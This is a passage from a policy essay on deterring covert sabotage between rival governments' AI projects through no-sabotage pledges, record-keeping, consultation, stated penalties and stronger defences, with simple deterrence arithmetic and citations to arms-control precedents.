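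The channel would be most useful when a third party is responsible. Dalton proposed that India and Pakistan promptly warn each other of threats to protected sites. A similar clause could oblige China to warn an American laboratory of a criminal plot against it. The laboratory would then know where to look and be less likely to blame Beijing. Dalton saw two obstacles. Agencies don't like to reveal how they learned of a plot, and the recipient may suspect that the sender arranged the attack and is giving the warning to avoid blame. A guilty government could also use the channel to lie, but it would be worse off if the lie were discovered.

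Both governments could agree to require AI developers to keep checkpoints, change logs and data hashes for a set period, and to store copies of the logs and hashes outside the company. Neither side would have to show these records to the other unless a dispute arose. Investigators could then repeat the suspect part of a run. If this raised the chance of noticing harm from 0.6 to 0.7 and of ruling out an accident from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of a penalty would rise from 0.105 to about 0.17. The penalty needed to deter sabotage would then fall from nearly ten times the gain to about six times.

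The Indian and Pakistani lists suggest that this might fail for military projects. A government could exempt these projects or leave them undisclosed, and sabotage against them would remain as hard to prove as before.

The parties could agree to show each other their evidence privately before accusing anyone in public. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar through the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements. The Soviets complained there that shelters the Americans had put over missile silos during construction work blocked the view of Soviet satellites. The Americans eventually made the shelters smaller, and neither side had to accuse the other publicly of cheating to settle the matter.

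An innocent government could use the consultation to hand over evidence that clears it, but a guilty one could use the time to erase logs and move its agents. The victim should therefore copy its evidence first, and the pledge should set a short deadline for the consultation. The effect on the last step is uncertain. Allies may be more willing to support a victim that has asked for an explanation and received a poor one, but quiet talks also make it easier for both governments to let the matter drop.

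Iklé's problem is that victims decide how to respond after the breach, when responding is inconvenient. A pledge could specify the response beforehand. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which establishes whether somebody has broken an agreement, from enforcement, which penalizes breaking it. The paper mentions severe economic sanctions as a familiar starting point for enforcement, although it discusses agreements to limit AI development rather than to prevent sabotage.

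Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks its AI projects, though they call this strategy risky. It seems poorly suited to covert sabotage. A rival may not believe that Washington would risk a war over a stalled training run whose cause was still in doubt, and if Washington did retaliate, it might strike the wrong country. A threat to suspend a particular kind of trade would be more believable, and the suspension would be easier to reverse. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep the threat somewhat ambiguous. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Such ambiguity may deter an attack on the whole power grid, but a saboteur who slows one model can be fairly sure that the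 damage is too small to provoke that response.

A more unusual possibility is to let a third country, rather than the victim, decide whether to punish a violation. Patell and Guest consider having the United States keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Two states could back a no-sabotage pledge in the same way, but the host country would need somebody it trusted to decide who was guilty. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today.

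If stated consequences raised the chance that the victim acts from 0.5 to 0.8, and the parties also kept good records, the chance of a penalty would be about 0.27. The penalty would then have to be a little under four times the gain to deter sabotage.

**Better defences** can make a pledge effective by reducing what a saboteur gains. Suppose a company gets better at finding tampering quickly and returning to a clean checkpoint, so that an attack that would have delayed it by three months now delays it by one, and the gain in the earlier example falls from 100 to 33. If the chances stay the same, the expected penalty without a pledge is 31.5, slightly too little to deter the saboteur. A pledge raises it to 42, which is enough now but was not when the gain was 100.

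Hendrycks and Khoja would object to strong defences, because they want AI projects to remain vulnerable and think a rival could see hardening as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if developers become very good at stopping hackers and covert saboteurs, a frightened rival may have no option left but missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

A pledge would do more to deter missile strikes than covert sabotage. The victim would notice the strike, know it was deliberate and usually know who had launched it. Even if the chance that the victim responded were still only 0.5, a penalty of twice the attacker's gain would be enough. But a government that expected to lose everything if its rival's project succeeded might strike anyway.
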